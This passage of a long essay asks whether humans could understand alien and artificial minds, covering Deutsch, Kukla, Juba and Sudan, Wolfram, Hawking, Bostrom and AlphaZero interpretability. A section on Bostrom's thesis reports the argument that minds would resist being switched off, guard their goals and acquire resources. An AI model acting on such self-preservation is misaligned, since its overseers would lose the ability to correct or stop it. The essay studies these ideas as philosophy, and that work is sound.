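But people who start with different observations may still arrive at the same explanation. *Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial life, gives the example of Mercury, where in some places the Sun rises, stops, sets and then rises again. Astronomers living elsewhere on Mercury would see the Sun move differently, and each group would scoff at the other's reports. Yet one theory explains both. Mercury rotates steadily but orbits the Sun at a varying speed, and when it is closest to the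 Sun it moves so fast that the Sun seems to go backwards. Astronomers from either place could work this out and teach it to the others.

Rescher compares alien science to the science of the remote future and concludes that we couldn't access either from our present position. The comparison supports Deutsch's view more than Rescher's. A chemist in 1750 couldn't have understood a modern paper on superconductivity, but people with much the same brains can understand it now. If alien science is beyond us only in that sense, we could in principle come to understand it.

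The philosopher André Kukla attacked the optimists' argument directly. The blog post *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016) sets out the argument as he presents it:

1. The laws of nature are the same everywhere.
2. So human and alien science will have some content in common.
3. This common content will make communication possible.

Kukla's main objection is what he calls the *selection problem*. Neither civilisation knows every scientific truth, so each may know a different selection. If two people each read a hundred books chosen at random from a library of a million, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that they have read any of the same books. Kukla claims that we have no idea how likely human and alien science are to overlap, not that the chance is as small as this. We therefore have no right to be confident that they overlap.

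Civilisations don't choose truths at random, however, and if Minsky is right, they all start with arithmetic or something close to it. Kukla answers the appeal to shared mathematics by saying that aliens might have a different mathematics. He also rejects the argument that anyone who sends radio messages must know some physics, because creatures could evolve organs for radio just as bats evolved sonar. The blog post reasonably replies that sending a signal between stars is a different problem. Kukla is right that intelligent beings need not have any science, since humans managed without it for most of their history, but people who expect to exchange equations with aliens don't have such beings in mind.

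He also argues that common ground is unnecessary, because babies learn a language without first discussing anything with its speakers. The blog post objects that babies already share much with adults, including their biology, their surroundings and perhaps an innate capacity for grammar. Kukla himself later used that capacity to argue for pessimism. His book *Extraterrestrials*, according to a publisher's description, draws on Chomsky's account of language learning to explain why humans will never be able to communicate with aliens. But that account is about how children learn without being taught. It doesn't rule out that adults could decipher an alien grammar slowly, with computers and many mistakes.

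Even if Kukla is right about the selection problem, it concerns only what each civilisation happens to know when they meet. They could still share their knowledge with each other. To show that alien science is beyond us, he would need to show that we couldn't learn it.

### Trying every interpreter

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, the computer scientists Juba and Sudan (2007) studied how a translator might begin. They imagined an extraterrestrial called Alice contacting a human called Bob, with no language in common.

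Juba and Sudan couldn't require Bob to learn exactly what Alice's words mean. If he took her word for "left" to mean "right" and her word for "clockwise" to mean "anticlockwise", and made every other matching swap, the two of them might have a long and sensible conversation without noticing. So Juba and Sudan gave Bob a goal he can recognise when he reaches it. He wants the correct answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him but that Alice can answer.

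An interpreter here is a program that turns Bob's questions into signals for Alice and turns her signals back into answers. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so Bob can list them all, starting with the shortest. He then proceeds as follows:

1. He picks an interpreter and uses it to question Alice.
2. He tests the answers in the way that Arthur tests Merlin in an interactive proof, with random questions that expose a false claim. A wrong interpreter may make Alice seem to talk nonsense or tell lies, but it can hardly ever pass the test.
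3. If the answers fail, he moves on to the next interpreter. If they pass, he accepts the result.

Some programs never finish, so Bob can't wait for each one to end before trying the next. Instead he works in rounds, running more interpreters and allowing more time in each. In the tenth round, for example, he runs the first ten interpreters, giving the first 512 steps, the second 256 and so on down to a single step for the tenth. Eventually he gives the right interpreter enough time to work.

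This works only if Alice is helpful, meaning that whatever Bob has already sent her, some efficient interpreter could still get the right answers from her. This excludes an alien who stops replying for good after Bob's first mistake.

Juba and Sudan proved that Bob can use this method to settle any question in PSPACE, the large class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory. For harder questions he can't reliably check what Alice seems to be telling him, and no other method will help if he can't assume anything about her language. Arthur, who understands Merlin but doesn't trust him, can settle the same questions as Bob, who may trust Alice but doesn't understand her.

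The idea also applies beyond mathematical questions. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) claims that, in general, communication is feasible if the two parties' goals are compatible and they can verify success. For example, humans and aliens who both wanted to dock two spacecraft could tell whether they had succeeded. The theory is less useful for understanding alien poetry, because there is no obvious test for having understood a poem.

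### Why the search takes so long

Each extra bit in an interpreter's length doubles the number of programs that Bob may have to try. If the shortest one that works has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ candidates of that length. Trying them all at a trillion a second would take him about 40 billion years. Yet 100 bits is only a dozen or so letters of text, and a realistic interpreter for an alien language would be vastly longer.

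Juba and Sudan also proved that no cleverer method can avoid this cost in every case. Suppose Alice replies only to messages that begin with a secret password of 100 bits, and answers anything else with silence. She counts as helpful, because an interpreter that adds the password would work perfectly. But her silence doesn't show Bob whether a wrong guess was nearly right, so he can't do better than try one password after another. (The proof assumes that he can't answer his question efficiently without her, which almost all experts believe but nobody has proved.)

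Learning a real language isn't much like guessing a password, because an explorer who learns the word for "water" finds "river" easier to learn, and a cooperative speaker repeats things and points. Juba and Sudan therefore suggest that Bob might be much faster if he could assume something about how Alice's language works. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal tried to build such help into Lincos, the language for messages to aliens that he published in 1960. It begins with elementary mathematics and works up to conversations between people. But Juba and Sudan point out that Freudenthal relied on a recipient sufficiently like a human being.

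This result makes the invariance theorem less reassuring. Even if an interpreter exists, people would still have to find it. If it were long and the aliens gave them no help, the search might take longer than the stars will last.

Even if Bob found a working interpreter, he might still not know Alice's language. In his slides for a talk, *Semantic Communication* (2009), Sudan says that Bob has learned it functionally but not formally. He can use it well enough to solve problems that he couldn't have solved alone, but he may have left and right the wrong way round. For Deutsch's purposes, the bigger difficulty is that Bob, like Arthur, gets a correct answer without an explanation. He could ask for one, but he has no equally reliable way to test whether he has understood it.

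Juba and Sudan also suggest how Alice could show that she is intelligent. She could send a hard puzzle, wait, and then send the solution. For example, she might send the product of two enormous prime numbers and later the primes themselves. Bob would see an apparently random number that he couldn't factor, and then find that he could get it by multiplying the two numbers that followed. This would be good evidence that the sender understood the puzzle, though Bob would have translated almost nothing.

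### Intelligence in the weather

In *Showing Off to the Universe*, Wolfram is more doubtful that any signal could prove we are special. He considers sending aliens an elaborate pattern made by a simple set of rules. He objects that many physical systems follow similarly simple rules and produce similar patterns, so aliens might mistake even our greatest achievement for an unusual crystal.

His reason is the *principle of computational equivalence*. Roughly, it says that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. One of his best examples is Rule 110, which updates a row of black and white squares step by step. A square becomes white if it and its two neighbours were all black, if all three were white, or if only the left neighbour was black. Otherwise it becomes black. Matthew Cook, who had worked for Wolfram,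 proved that Rule 110 is a universal computer, given the right starting pattern.

The principle is also why Wolfram was willing to call the swirls on his imaginary planet an alien intelligence. Wolfram Science's *Intelligence in the Universe* adds that if intelligence is the ability to do sophisticated computation, it needn't take billions of years to evolve and we should find it everywhere. Wolfram thinks people are nearly right when they say the weather has a mind of its own. In *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), he said we don't usually call such computation intelligence because it doesn't seem like the human kind.

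Deutsch and Wolfram both start from universal computation, but Deutsch concludes that every thinking being is like us, and Wolfram concludes that most of the universe's intelligence is too unlike ours for us to notice. The Last Theory's *Think like an alien with Stephen Wolfram* (2026), the notes to a podcast episode, asks how far different observers can share their experience. Its examples include dogs, which map their world by scent, and AI image generators, which work on many parts of a picture at once, whereas we put our thoughts into words one after another.

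The principle of computational equivalence is a conjecture, and Cook's proof covers only one system, Rule 110. Even a proof that the atmosphere could be a universal computer wouldn't show that it is computing anything in particular. Rule 110 needs a carefully chosen starting pattern to do useful computation, whereas a storm starts from whatever conditions happen to be present.

Minsky had already answered this kind of suggestion in 1985. He imagined a critic who wondered whether storms, streams and stones might be intelligent in other ways, and replied that it makes no sense to call them intelligent if we can't say how their intelligence resembles ours. Davidson would presumably have made a similar point about calling thunder a language.

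Juba and Sudan's method gives a practical way to settle some of these cases. Bob could try interpreters on a thunderstorm as well as on Alice. An interpreter has to be efficient, and Bob's question is too hard for any efficient program to answer alone. So if an interpreter and the storm together reliably answered it, the storm would have to be contributing something. Wolfram could count that as a success. But unless the storm could also explain the answer, Bob would only have found a way to use the weather as a computer, and Deutsch would see no reason to call the storm a person.

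## Would an advanced civilisation share our values and culture?

People might understand an advanced civilisation's physics and still be appalled by its family life. But Deutsch thinks there is a limit to how strange such a civilisation could seem. He expects it to have the values that let people find and correct their mistakes, because he thinks no society can make progress for long without them. He doesn't expect it to have our music or forms of marriage.

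### Why most societies stand still

Deutsch's reasons start with how ideas survive. His 1994 essay *The evolution of culture*, which he later reworked for *The Beginning of Infinity*, uses Dawkins's word *meme* for an idea that affects behaviour and can pass from one person to another. A meme lasts only if, repeatedly, its holders behave in a way that lets others pick it up and those others choose to act on it, although each of them can think of many variants and may prefer one. Deutsch says one might consider it a miracle that any idea is passed on unchanged more than once.

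An idea can pass both tests because it is useful, or because it stops people from criticising it. Suppose a village believes that beans grow well among maize, and also that anyone who doubts the rain priest will bring hail. The first belief lasts because farmers who test it get more food, while the second lasts because nobody dares to test it, even if it does the village no good. Similarly, the genes for a peacock's huge tail spread because peahens prefer it, although it makes the species less likely to survive.

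Deutsch calls a society *static* if its members can expect its morals, technology and way of life to change little in their lifetimes, even through wars and famines. Such a society stays the same by suppressing criticism, which blocks improvements as well as mistakes. He told Harris that nearly all humans have lived like this. For most of prehistory, tools changed so slowly that researchers can't distinguish tools made ten thousand years apart. A few societies began to make criticism a habit, but every attempt failed except the European Enlightenment of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. It left the West with what Popper called a *tradition of criticism*, in which people habitually look for faults in their own customs.

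Deutsch applies the same reasoning to aliens. A civilisation that can cross interstellar space has solved a long series of problems, including many that its own inventions caused. Nobody guesses right every time, so its members must have been able to criticise and replace theories, laws and rulers. They can't have confined this freedom to physics, because nobody knows in advance which settled belief is blocking the next discovery. So a civilisation far ahead of ours must have institutions that correct errors in morality as well as in science.

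The Soviet Union is a partial counterexample. It launched the first satellite in 1957, when its government still protected Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics and whose critics had lost their jobs and sometimes their lives. Deutsch can answer that the Soviet Union fell behind and collapsed in 1991, and that seventy years is very short compared with the time an interstellar civilisation would need. But he has only one example of lasting rapid progress, so it is hard to know which of its features are essential. An alien species might, for example, make progress through a few very old individuals who criticise their own ideas harshly and never listen to anyone else.

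A society can also reserve its tolerance for its own members. In 1660 a group of Englishmen founded the Royal Society to test claims to knowledge, and in the same year Charles II chartered the company that went on to ship enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807. Critics did end it, as Deutsch would expect, but until then the country's institutions had not protected the Africans its traders enslaved.

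### Hawking's warning

The physicist Stephen Hawking thought that contact with aliens could go very badly for us. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) quotes him on nomads in massive ships who have used up their home planet and are looking for others to conquer. He called trying to contact aliens "a little too risky" and compared their arrival to Columbus's in America. According to ZME Science, he repeated the comparison in 2016 and advised people to be wary of answering a signal. The writer David Brin, in *The Other Kind of Aliens* (2010), summarises Hawking's argument that living things use as many resources as they can and find new ambitions as their power grows. On this view, if aliens wanted our solar system for a project, our protests would be like an ant colony's objections to a car park.

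Deutsch replied in chapter 9 of *The Beginning of Infinity* that the visitors would find little here worth stealing. Anyone who can cross the galaxy must be able to turn one element into another easily, so they wouldn't need our gold or water. Only the sun's mass would be worth having, and every star has mass. Even if they were collecting stars for a vast engineering project, they would lose almost nothing by leaving out the inhabited systems. The astronomer Mark Showalter similarly doubts that aliens would want Earth's particular mix of amino acids for food or come to a sun as weak as ours for energy. In Naval's *Aliens Would Visit for Knowledge, Not Resources* (2021), Brett Hall, who explains Deutsch's work in podcasts, suggests that knowledge is the only thing such visitors could lack.

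Deutsch also thinks hiding could be dangerous, because well-meaning aliens might send robots to mine the solar system if they believed it was empty. He calls Hawking's advice *blind pessimism*, the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe. He objects that it rests on the unsupported assumption that our present situation is safe.

These are good replies to the fear of theft, but visitors could still harm us through indifference, as builders seldom go round an ant colony even when they could. Deutsch answers that we wouldn't be like ants to the visitors, because all universal explainers are people. Yet recognising someone as a person doesn't guarantee decent treatment. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that Native Americans were truly human and that nobody should enslave them or take their property, but the conquest went on. So Deutsch's answer also depends on his claim that lasting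 progress is possible only with the objective values that the Enlightenment began to discover. On that view, the visitors' morality would differ from ours but wouldn't resemble that of the conquistadors.

Bremner (2010), in *Keep quiet… there might be aliens listening*, reports a more cautious version of this hope. The physicist GianCarlo Ghirardi thought that aliens should develop ethically as they develop scientifically, if they were anything like humans. Practical Ethics' *What intelligent alien life can tell us about morality* (2010) adds that our moral thinking has improved greatly since the industrial revolution began, even if our behaviour lags behind. Anyone who expects a vastly superior species to share the conquistadors' goals is also being pessimistic about our own descendants.

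Moral progress might not make the visitors safe for us, though. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies rise and fall, imagines aliens who hold all life sacred and find some of our customs repugnant. They could destroy our culture without killing anybody. Governments in Canada and Australia took indigenous children from their families for much the same reason, and many of the officials believed they were helping. Deutsch would expect an advanced civilisation to persuade us rather than force us, but those governments belonged to the tradition of criticism he admires.

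### The machine that couldn't think of uranium

Deutsch has another argument, about individual minds rather than societies. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Pinker followed Hume in saying that a system's goals are separate from how well it computes, and asked why a powerful artificial mind shouldn't serve people happily for ever. Deutsch answered that such a mind wouldn't be a general intelligence, because no mind can be both creative and obedient.

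In Deutsch's example, someone in 1900 asks how to produce as much electricity as people would want in the year 2000. Part of the answer lay in the uranium atom. Physicists had just discovered radioactivity, but nobody expected it to lead to a solution. A machine built in 1900 that couldn't think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch argued that any list of permitted topics would eventually fail in the same way. He said that even winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and solving crossword puzzles.

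Pinker accepted that such a machine would need unlimited knowledge, but asked, "why would it need no constraints on goals?" He meant goals in the sense that a thermostat has one, because it acts to bring the actual temperature closer to the set temperature. Deutsch replied that a thermostat isn't creative. A creative machine in 1900 would have had to decide whether to pursue steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy, and it would have needed values to choose between them. Unless it could change those values, it would have got stuck once it had tried everything they allowed.

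Pinker thought this would mean that nobody could use a machine to develop a new medicine without giving it complete freedom to act in the world. Hard problems have so many possible solutions that letting a machine act without limits didn't seem to him the best way to search them, and he preferred to build machines as tools rather than as rivals.

The uranium example works much better for knowledge than for goals. Steam and solar energy are means, and a machine could keep changing its mind about which to use while its only goal remained electricity. Deutsch's argument is stronger when goals conflict. Suppose the machine wants cheap power and healthy workers, then learns that uranium gives some miners cancer twenty years later. Its designers in 1900 are unlikely to have told it how to weigh that risk against the benefits, so it would have to decide for itself, but another machine with the same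 knowledge could decide differently.

People revise their goals. Deutsch told Harris that some people learn to love parachuting despite an inborn fear of heights, and that others choose never to have sex. In an interview with the economist Cowen (2021), he cited the monument in Oxford to men who chose to burn at the stake rather than give way in a dispute that hardly anybody now cares about. He concludes that morality is a kind of knowledge. In his view, people start with inborn likes and dislikes and improve on them by correcting errors, and no fixed foundation determines all their values.

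But when Harris asked whether some deep principle would stop people from building a machine that cared only about making paper clips, Deutsch said no. He said our culture has ways to prevent such a project, but they might fail. The editor of the book containing Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* notes that several other contributors would consider it dangerous to let an artificial mind conjecture freely, as Deutsch wants. Deutsch's argument gives reason to think that creative minds can change their goals, but not that they will end up with goals like ours.

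### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

The paper clip example comes from Bostrom. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), he proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A *final goal* is something a mind wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. A brilliant mind could therefore devote itself to counting grains of sand or calculating digits of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind whose final goal is to be stupid, since it would not stay intelligent for long.

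He also expects minds with very different final goals to share many instrumental ones. They would want to go on existing, because a machine built to count grains of sand, for example, can't count them once it is switched off. They would also want to keep their final goals unchanged, improve their thinking and technology, and acquire resources. Steve Omohundro had already used economic theory to draw up a similar list. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) mentions Mark Waser's proposal to add cooperation, on the grounds that being social helps achieve most goals, but also reports that other writers disagree.

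If Bostrom is right, aliens could behave like Hawking's nomads even if their goals sound harmless. A mind that wants to know as many digits of pi as possible, for example, will never have enough computers. Deutsch told Harris that he could hardly imagine a superintelligence running short of atoms, because the universe has plenty. That is true for most purposes, but not for a goal that has no limit.

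Bostrom's claim that minds would protect their final goals is also a problem for Deutsch's argument about uranium. Gandhi could take a pill that would make him enjoy murder, but he would refuse because he doesn't want the murders that would follow. Similarly, a creative mind might be able to revise any of its goals and still choose never to revise the ones it cares about most. Deutsch denies that people have a definite set of fundamental goals to protect, and this seems right about people. Evolved aliens might not have one either. But Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and even a species without definite goals could build a machine with one clear goal.

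### The space of possible minds

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how different from us a mind could be. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he pictures a huge map of minds, where one tiny circle contains all humans and a slightly larger one contains all life on Earth. In "The Design Space of Minds-in-General" (2008), he considers only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits. There could be up to 2 to the power of a trillion of them, so any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

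The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying the space of possible minds in 1984. According to Yampolskiy, Sloman thought this space had many discontinuities, rather than being a smooth continuum or a simple division between things with minds and things without. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain those abilities by the software the minds run. His picture fits badly with Deutsch's guess that only one threshold matters.

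Yampolskiy tries to describe the space of possible minds mathematically. He treats every mind as a program, so each one has a number, as Turing's machines do. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he takes one whose favourite number is *N*, copies it and changes the favourite to *N* + 1, and so on. In principle, someone could generate every mind by counting upwards and keeping the numbers that encode one, but recognising those numbers would be difficult because a theorem by the logician Henry Rice rules out any general method for telling which programs have a property of this sort.

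But the number of possible minds tells us little about how much they differ, since infinitely many minds could disagree only about their favourite number. Nor does a large number of minds refute a general claim about them. No program of a trillion bits can solve the halting problem, although that claim too had 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. Deutsch hopes that something similar is true of explanation. Nobody has proved such a theorem about values, so Yudkowsky's warning has more force there.

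Yampolskiy also argues that there are minds no human could fully understand. A human mind has a finite number of states, and some minds have far more, so we couldn't match each of their states with a different one of ours. This argument sets too high a standard for understanding. Deutsch doesn't claim that people understand anything completely, and he told Cowen that they don't completely understand even the prime numbers.

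### Could we be alike as explainers and unlike in values?

Two minds can agree about how the world works but disagree about how to use that knowledge. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and fertiliser made with his process now helps feed billions of people. In 1915 he directed the release of chlorine gas at Ypres. A pacifist chemist could have accepted all of Haber's chemistry and still refused to work with him.

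Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" (2009) takes this much further. Human explorers meet a species that eats most of its own children and regards this as the essence of goodness. The humans soon learn that the species has far more young than it can feed, and that among its ancestors, parents who spared their own took food from everyone else. The explorers fully understand this explanation and are still horrified. The story is consistent with Deutsch's view that all explainers can understand the same things.

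So Bostrom and Deutsch could both be right if Deutsch's claim is only about understanding. They conflict because Deutsch also believes in objective moral truths, and would expect two civilisations that kept correcting their errors to converge on them. A failed prediction can show that a scientific theory is wrong, but it is less clear what would show the child-eaters that they were wrong if none of the adults ever had regrets. Their children, as explainers, could tell them why they don't want to die, but the adults would have to care about the children's reasons.

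Deutsch doesn't expect close agreement at any given time. He told Harris that the values of people 20,000 years from now would presumably be alien to us, and that we might find them horrible, just as people 20,000 years ago might be horrified by acceptable things in our society. By his account, an advanced civilisation could be morally better than ours and look monstrous to us. We would recognise how its members argue, but perhaps not many of their conclusions.

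### What biology would lead us to expect

Evolution makes some kinds of alien mind more likely than others. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020) that complex life anywhere must come from natural selection, so it will have faced many of the same problems as life on Earth. He expects intelligent aliens to be social and to have something like language, because a species can build advanced technology only if its members cooperate and share information.

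*Convergent evolution* happens when unrelated species independently evolve similar features. For example, octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens and a retina, though their last common ancestor did not. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected many such cases in *Life's Solution* (2003). He concluded that evolution on a suitable planet would very probably produce something like humans, but that suitable planets might be extremely rare.

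Aliens who were similar to us wouldn't necessarily be good news. Conway Morris subtitled a 2011 paper about extraterrestrials "and preparing for the worst", partly because of how humans have behaved. Big Think's *Hawking's Warning* quotes the biologist Blair Csuti, who defended Hawking by arguing that evolution would have selected aliens for self-preservation, as it did life on Earth.

Small differences in biology could also lead to large differences in morals. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. In the 1960s the biologist William Hamilton worked out a rule for when evolution favours helping a relative. Roughly, a gene for helping spreads if

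*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the relative gains, both counted in offspring, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For human sisters *r* is a half, so the gain has to be more than twice the loss. For honeybee sisters with the same father *r* is three quarters, and for clones it is 1. A species of clones might see nothing heroic in dying for two sisters and find our inheritance laws bizarre. They could still teach us chemistry, and Hamilton's rule would help us to understand why they found us so selfish.

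### Maya dates and alien machines

Anthropologists have more experience than anyone else of trying to understand unfamiliar societies. Several of them warn against easy assumptions about aliens in *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*, a collection edited by the psychologist Douglas Vakoch and published by NASA in 2014. In it, Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley discuss the Maya of Central America. Scholars could read Maya numbers and dates by the end of the nineteenth century, but this didn't enable them to read the rest of the script. Because they could read little besides the numbers and dates, some leading scholars pictured a peaceful people led by priests who watched the stars.

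From the 1950s, Yuri Knorozov and others showed that many of the signs stood for sounds, which let scholars connect them with living Mayan languages. The inscriptions were largely about kings, wars and captives. Scholars had formed a quite mistaken idea of what the Maya cared about from the arithmetic and astronomy they shared with them. Exchanging equations with an alien civilisation could mislead us about its character in the same way. Aliens would probably be harder to understand, since the Maya were human and millions of people still speak Mayan languages.

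In the same volume, John Traphagan recalls Ruth Benedict's study of Japan during the Second World War. She couldn't go there, so she relied on books, films and interviews with Japanese people in the United States. Critics later complained that she had described a varied and changing country as if everyone in it thought alike. People could easily make the same mistake if they received a signal from one group on another planet. An advanced civilisation may not have a single set of values, just as Earth doesn't.

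Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, thinks any aliens we meet may not be biological. He argues that other civilisations could be millions of years older than ours, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". If so, most of them would long ago have replaced their brains with machines. In BBVA OpenMind's *Interstellar Travel and Post-Humans*, Rees has similar hopes for our remote descendants, who may transcend human limitations far from Earth. The reviewer of Deutsch's book in The New York Review of Books imagines minds "expanding in quality far beyond anything that we can imagine", which Deutsch thinks is impossible.

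Deutsch's history of static societies counts against Dick's principle. Humans could have improved their knowledge for hundreds of thousands of years and mostly didn't, so an alien culture might not improve its intelligence either. But if post-biological civilisations exist, we can learn less about them from bees and octopuses. Their values might depend on what their makers chose, or failed to choose, and Bostrom's thesis would matter more. They would still begin with their makers' culture, as Deutsch expects our own machines to do.

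### A mind without a purpose we can find

In *Solaris*, Lem drops an assumption that everyone in these arguments shares, that an alien would want something we could describe. When the novel begins, scientists have been studying the planet's ocean for about a century and have filled a library with descriptions of the enormous shapes that rise out of it and collapse again. Some think that one type of shape is a calculation. Others think the ocean has gone mad, is dying, or has no mind at all.

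After the scientists fire X-rays at the ocean, each of them wakes to find a visitor. Kelvin's is Harey, his wife, who killed herself ten years earlier. She looks and talks as he remembers her, and she doesn't know that she isn't the real Harey. The ocean has evidently made her from his memories. Nobody can tell whether she is a gift, a punishment, an experiment or just an involuntary reaction. The scientists then transmit a recording of Kelvin's brain activity into the ocean, and no more visitors come, but they don't know what that means either.

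The ocean is incomprehensible because the scientists can't find a reason for anything it does, not because it is too fast or its signals are too faint. It knows Kelvin's mind well enough to recreate his wife, and the scientists can even work out what the copy's body is made of. The ocean is more radically different from us than Bostrom's sand-counter, whose goal can be described in one sentence.

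Deutsch could fairly say that a century without an explanation proves very little, since physicists took nearly half that long to explain superconductivity. Lem was also writing a novel, so he could leave the ocean unexplained for as long as he liked. The ocean may not create explanations at all. It may steady its planet's orbit by instinct, as a bird builds a nest, in which case it isn't a universal explainer and Deutsch's claim doesn't cover it. But the scientists can't tell whether it is an explainer, and real explorers might not be able to either. Deutsch says that all explainers are people, and he offers no reliable test for identifying explainers when we can't understand anything they do.

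### Would they matter more than we do?

If aliens explained themselves and told us that their lives were worth more than ours, Deutsch would reject the claim. He told Cowen that there is "only one kind of people", with no fundamental difference between humans and artificial minds, or between adults and children. He said that we don't give the most creative person in the world more votes or rights, because a political system has to follow rules and can't depend on knowing who is right in a dispute.

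The philosopher Allen Buchanan defended a similar view in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009). A being has *moral status* if others have to take account of it for its own sake. Buchanan thinks personhood is a threshold. Beings who can give reasons, respond to them and hold each other to account are persons, and all persons have equal status, even if some are much better at these things than others. On this view, an alien genius would have no stronger right to life than a human, just as a professor of logic has no stronger right to life than a plumber.

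Jeff McMahan is less sure. In "Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement" (2009), he notes that most people think persons have a higher status than animals because of their greater mental capacities. If greater capacities can raise a being's status once, they might do so again. A defender of equality has to explain why there is a threshold just below us but none above us. Nagel's species of permanent nine-year-olds might also have thought there was no threshold above them.

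Thomas Douglas explains what a higher moral status could mean in "Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status" (2013). Most people would kill a rat to save a human life but think it wrong to kill one person to save several others. So a person has more immunity to permissible harm than a rat. A *supra-person* would have even more, so it might be permissible to sacrifice one of us to save one of them. Douglas argues that Buchanan fails to rule this out. He adds that creating such beings would not necessarily make the overall distribution of immunity worse, because they would gain the protection we lost.

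Deutsch's theory offers an answer to McMahan that Buchanan doesn't have. If people can create every possible explanation, nothing could be a better explainer in principle, so the threshold isn't arbitrary. But this works only if he is right about universality and if the ability to explain is what gives a being its status. Cowen mentioned Peter Singer, for whom the capacity to suffer matters most. Deutsch thought it unlikely that suffering and explaining are separate, and admitted that he would have to change his mind about several things if they were. He added that if suffering is separate, it has little physical effect, while explanations can transform planets. The power to transform planets isn't a reason to think explainers have rights, though.

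The threshold may not be sharp, either. Deutsch places gorillas below it, citing Richard Byrne's observations that gorillas with disabled thumbs keep making a movement that no longer helps them get at their food, as if they had never known what it was for. Cowen objected that children don't begin to explain things at any single moment. Deutsch answered with his point about Einstein's votes, which is a reason to treat everyone above the threshold equally but doesn't help us find the threshold.

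Harris told Deutsch that if we built a conscious machine with an unimaginably greater capacity for happiness and creativity than ours, it would be, from a dispassionate point of view, "more important than us". The same would apply to an alien, which could have more to lose than we do even if we understood everything it told us. If Buchanan is right, an alien far beyond our understanding could still have the same moral status as us, as long as it could give us reasons we were able to answer.

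## What do artificial systems that outperform people show?

We have no alien minds to study, but people have built machines that beat the best human chess players and settle problems that mathematicians couldn't. Nobody wrote down the ideas these machines use, because the machines learned from practice or from examples. Researchers can stop such a machine in the middle of a calculation, read every number inside it, change one and see what happens, which they couldn't do with an alien they had contacted only by radio.

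Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has called advanced AI an "alien mind". According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026), he means that it comes from a process fundamentally different from biological thinking and can't be compared with human intelligence on a single scale. A system might be far better than people at some things and just different at others. He has in mind systems that are starting to do research, use computers, work together and act with less and less supervision. Such systems could be alien in this sense without having any concept that people couldn't learn.

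In the dialogue that Walker hosted in 2023, Deutsch said he didn't think ChatGPT was creative and saw no sign of a machine that could think in general. Pinker thought it was pretty creative, and mentioned a poem about electrons that Deutsch had put on his website. Deutsch answered that this was a matter of how we use words, since even a calculator can produce a number that nobody has seen before. He still wanted to keep using ChatGPT, and he expected real thinking machines to come one day. Since he counts such machines as people, he thought making them do huge computations for us would be slavery.

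Deutsch holds that a system that isn't creative can't be a universal explainer. Pinker offered some support for treating chatbots and people differently. He said that children learn to talk in about three years, forming explanations as they do, while a language model extracts statistical patterns from the equivalent of 30,000 years of text. But a difference in how two systems learn doesn't prove that only one of them can explain things, and AI systems have become much more capable since 2023.

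We can use these systems to test whether people can learn ideas that no person thought of first. This is closely related to Deutsch's claim that all explainers are alike, which the systems can't test directly if he is right about them.

### Teaching a machine's chess to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that human players don't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

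AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out sequences of moves. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, with 16,384 in the layer the researchers mainly used. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

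They found the weights by comparing the play that AlphaZero chose with play that it rejected:

1. They took a position, the line of moves that the search preferred, and several worse lines that it had also considered.
2. They recorded the network's numbers after each move in each line.
3. They looked for weights that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as the worse lines at every step. If the plan was to avoid something, the preferred line needed the lower score instead.
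4. They chose weights whose sizes added up to as little as possible. This makes many of the weights zero and removes irrelevant information.

Suppose the network had only three numbers, which were 5, 2 and 7 after the preferred move and 1, 2 and 7 after a worse one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 would be enough to score the preferred move higher, at 5 rather than 1.

The researchers first checked the method on concepts people already have. For simple ones, such as which pieces are on the board, the weights gave the right order for 99 per cent of new examples. For a more varied set taken from the chess program Stockfish, the figure was about 76 per cent.

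To find more advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which initially chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. This student practised on examples of the concept and was then tested on new ones. The test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

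The researchers also tested whether the remaining concepts were new to people. They gave AlphaZero 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from games between strong human players. In the main layer, the network's internal values varied in 8,269 independent ways for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, although the two sets of positions were about equally varied. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 in every thousand of the original concepts passed both tests.

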